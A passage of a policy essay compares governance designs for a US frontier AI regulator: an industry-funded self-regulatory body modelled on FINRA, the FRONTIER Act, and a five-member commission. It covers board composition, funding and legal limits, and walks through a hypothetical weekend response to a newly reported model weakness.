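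Officials then circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation, but by August it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 3 September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described the administration as reportedly considering such an organisation.

An executive order could not have made membership compulsory or the body's rules binding, because only Congress can do that, as Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Without Congress, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can exempt such agreements from competition law. The government could then refuse to buy AI from companies that ignored the agreed standards. That might be a strong incentive for a large developer,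 but one willing to lose government contracts could still ignore the standards.

Thomas also specifies much of what Hassabis left out. Developers would elect the industry members instead of having one seat each, and independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas would build the supervising agency from CAISI, inside the Commerce Department. The agency would have to approve every rule and could write its own if the board missed a deadline for producing one.

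### Who should sit on the board, and who should pay?

The most practical argument for involving industry is money. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that rate, 200 evaluators would cost $200 million a year, excluding the cost of running tests. That is twice the annual amount the earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act authorised for CAISI. Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency charge fees and pay such salaries, but Thomas notes that it has never given one agency all of these freedoms, while it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations. Industry members would also bring knowledge that outsiders lack. A developer might accept costly safety measures more readily if its rivals had to adopt them too, which is why an article in Lawfare presents supervised self-regulation as a solution to a collective action problem.

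Since *Slaughter*, a further argument for a private board is that the president can't dismiss its members. This protection is limited, because courts do not let a private body's rules take effect without a government agency's approval, and the president can dismiss whoever leads that agency. A president who disliked the board's rules could have the agency reject them all. The board could still test models and publish the results, so its independence would protect its judgements about risk much better than its power to act on them.

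In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former government or policy specialists, object to industry funding. They compare it with the fees credit-rating agencies took from the companies whose debt they rated, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining what counts as safe. Thomas's answer is to charge sellers of computing power instead of developers, within limits set by statute. This would stop any one developer from threatening to withhold its share, though several of the largest sellers also build frontier models or own stakes in companies that do.

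FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry, so if the industry members vote together, they need only two others for a majority. Nguyen and colleagues mention the related worry of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest. Thomas's rule for choosing independent members might make this worse, because a candidate would need majorities of both the sitting independent members and the industry members. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry members could block anyone they expected to be too strict. Thomas wants independent members whom the industry respects, but it may be hard to tell whether industry members respect a candidate or are just comfortable with them.

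Both sides can cite FINRA's recent record. In 2026 it began examining some firms every six years instead of every four (FinTech Global, *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*). At a congressional hearing in March, an investor advocate called its reforms a "path towards securities industry appeasement" (ThinkAdvisor, *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*, 2026). A majority of public members on its board evidently doesn't guarantee strictness. But the government was also loosening many rules, and a public agency might have done the same. Witnesses at the hearing generally wanted FINRA to stay independent, with closer supervision by the SEC.

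In September 2026 the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published two critiques of the idea. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, objects that companies are raising the alarm about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants workers and civil society to take part in decisions. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, makes a narrower argument from the history of finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026). He accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it, and he worries that a hastily built system might entrench a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. This objection applies more to Hassabis's plan than to Thomas's, which lets a public agency write rules and punish developers directly.

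ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would likewise let developers advise on standards but leave the final decision and the penalties to the government. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments, with no outside standard to stop it. That record matters for how much weight to give industry expertise, because the developers understood the risks well enough to write the commitments.

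Another objection is that a self-regulatory body for AI might begin as a partnership and end as an arm of the government. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts how Congress gave the SEC more and more control over the brokers' self-regulator, especially in 1975, after the private body's work had fallen short. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Constitution allows such a body, a question Kevin Frazier addresses in a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The two objections conflict, because the federal control that Cato regrets also makes the arrangement easier to defend in court.

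Thomas expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals, because each rule costs some companies more than others. That seems unlikely for tests that every member finds slow and expensive. Developers would share an interest there, like the mobile operators Bergman and Fredén studied.

### A commission for digital platforms

The best-known bill to create a commission is the Digital Platform Commission Act, which Senator Michael Bennet introduced in 2022 and reintroduced in revised form with Senator Peter Welch in 2023. Neither version became law. The president would appoint five commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, with no more than three from one party. A separate council, including platform representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts, would draft codes of conduct for the commission to consider.

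Industry would thus have seats on the body that writes drafts but not on the one that votes on them. The Hassabis and Thomas proposals give industry a part in both steps. Bennet wrote the bill mainly for social media and other large platforms, though the 2023 version also covered some AI services. It therefore offers a structure for a frontier AI regulator more than a ready set of powers. In a 2025 paper on the design of a digital regulator, the consumer group Public Knowledge compared a commission with other forms.

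### One Friday under three regulators

To see the differences, suppose that at five o'clock on a Friday a large developer reports that users can make its newest released model attack the control systems of power stations. No attack has happened yet, and a proper fix will take two weeks. The commission below has five seats and a quorum of three, like the Federal Communications Commission.

| | FRONTIER Act | Industry-funded body | Five-member commission |
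|---|---|---|---|
| Who can restrict the model | The Commerce Secretary | Open in Hassabis's essay; in Thomas's design, mainly the supervising agency | The members together |
| Vote or confirmation | None | Open | A majority of those taking part |
| Who can object | The developer, first to the Secretary and later in court | Open in Hassabis's essay; in Thomas's design, the board, the agency and then a court hear appeals | Dissenting members in public, the developer in court |
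| If a post is vacant | An acting Secretary can sign | The board can fill its own seats, but the agency may have no leader | With fewer than three members, nobody can act |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would go to the Under Secretary, and the Secretary could sign a provisional order that evening. Before signing, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger left no time to do so. Congress would receive the order by Monday, and the developer would have until the following Monday to request a hearing. The order could last up to 45 days, long after the fix was ready.

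The bill's definitions might cause trouble before any of this happened. A newly found weakness that has harmed nobody is probably not a "critical safety incident". But large developers must also report catastrophic risks, and the weakness would count as one if the attacks could do enough damage. The Secretary's lawyers would then have to decide whether a model that a person directs step by step is attacking "with no meaningful human oversight". If they decide it isn't, they could argue that the model gives help with a cyber weapon and that people can't get this help elsewhere.

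A vacancy in the Under Secretary's office would matter more in the months before the Friday than on the day itself. The Secretary could appoint a replacement without the Senate, but the bill doesn't specify whether an order is valid if there was nobody to consult, and a developer might well raise the point in court. A longer vacancy could leave no rules or licensed verification organisations in place when the report arrived.

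If the industry-funded body were still in its voluntary phase, its staff could only ask the developer to restrict the model. Hassabis expects developers to work with the body on critical weaknesses found after release, but does not describe what happens if a developer refuses. In Thomas's design, the supervising agency would handle suspensions, so a public official would still have to be available on Friday night. Thomas also reserves suspension for major violations, so the agency may have no grounds to act against a developer that passed every test and reported the weakness promptly. A statute could provide those grounds by allowing suspension for danger alone.

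If the board voted on the restriction itself, some of the members voting would work for the developer's competitors. They might understand the weakness better than the other members, but their employers would gain customers if the model went offline. Neither proposal settles whether they could vote. Excluding them would leave the independent members without the expertise that was the main reason for giving industry seats on the board.

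The commission could act over the weekend if its chair could reach enough members. US law normally requires a week's public notice of a meeting, but a majority can vote to shorten the notice period, and members can also vote on paper. The order would need three votes with all five seats filled, or two if only three members took part. If four members split evenly, there would be no order unless the statute let the chair act alone until the others could confirm or cancel the decision.

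The three designs also differ in what can happen when the people in charge don't want to act. Commissioners in the minority could publish their reasons for wanting a restriction, and the staff of an industry-funded body could release their test results if its rules allowed it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then decline to issue an order. The president could dismiss the Secretary but could not lawfully restrict the model on that ground without an order from a Secretary. The developer could still switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June, unless it had published the model for download. None of the three regulators could then get the copies back.
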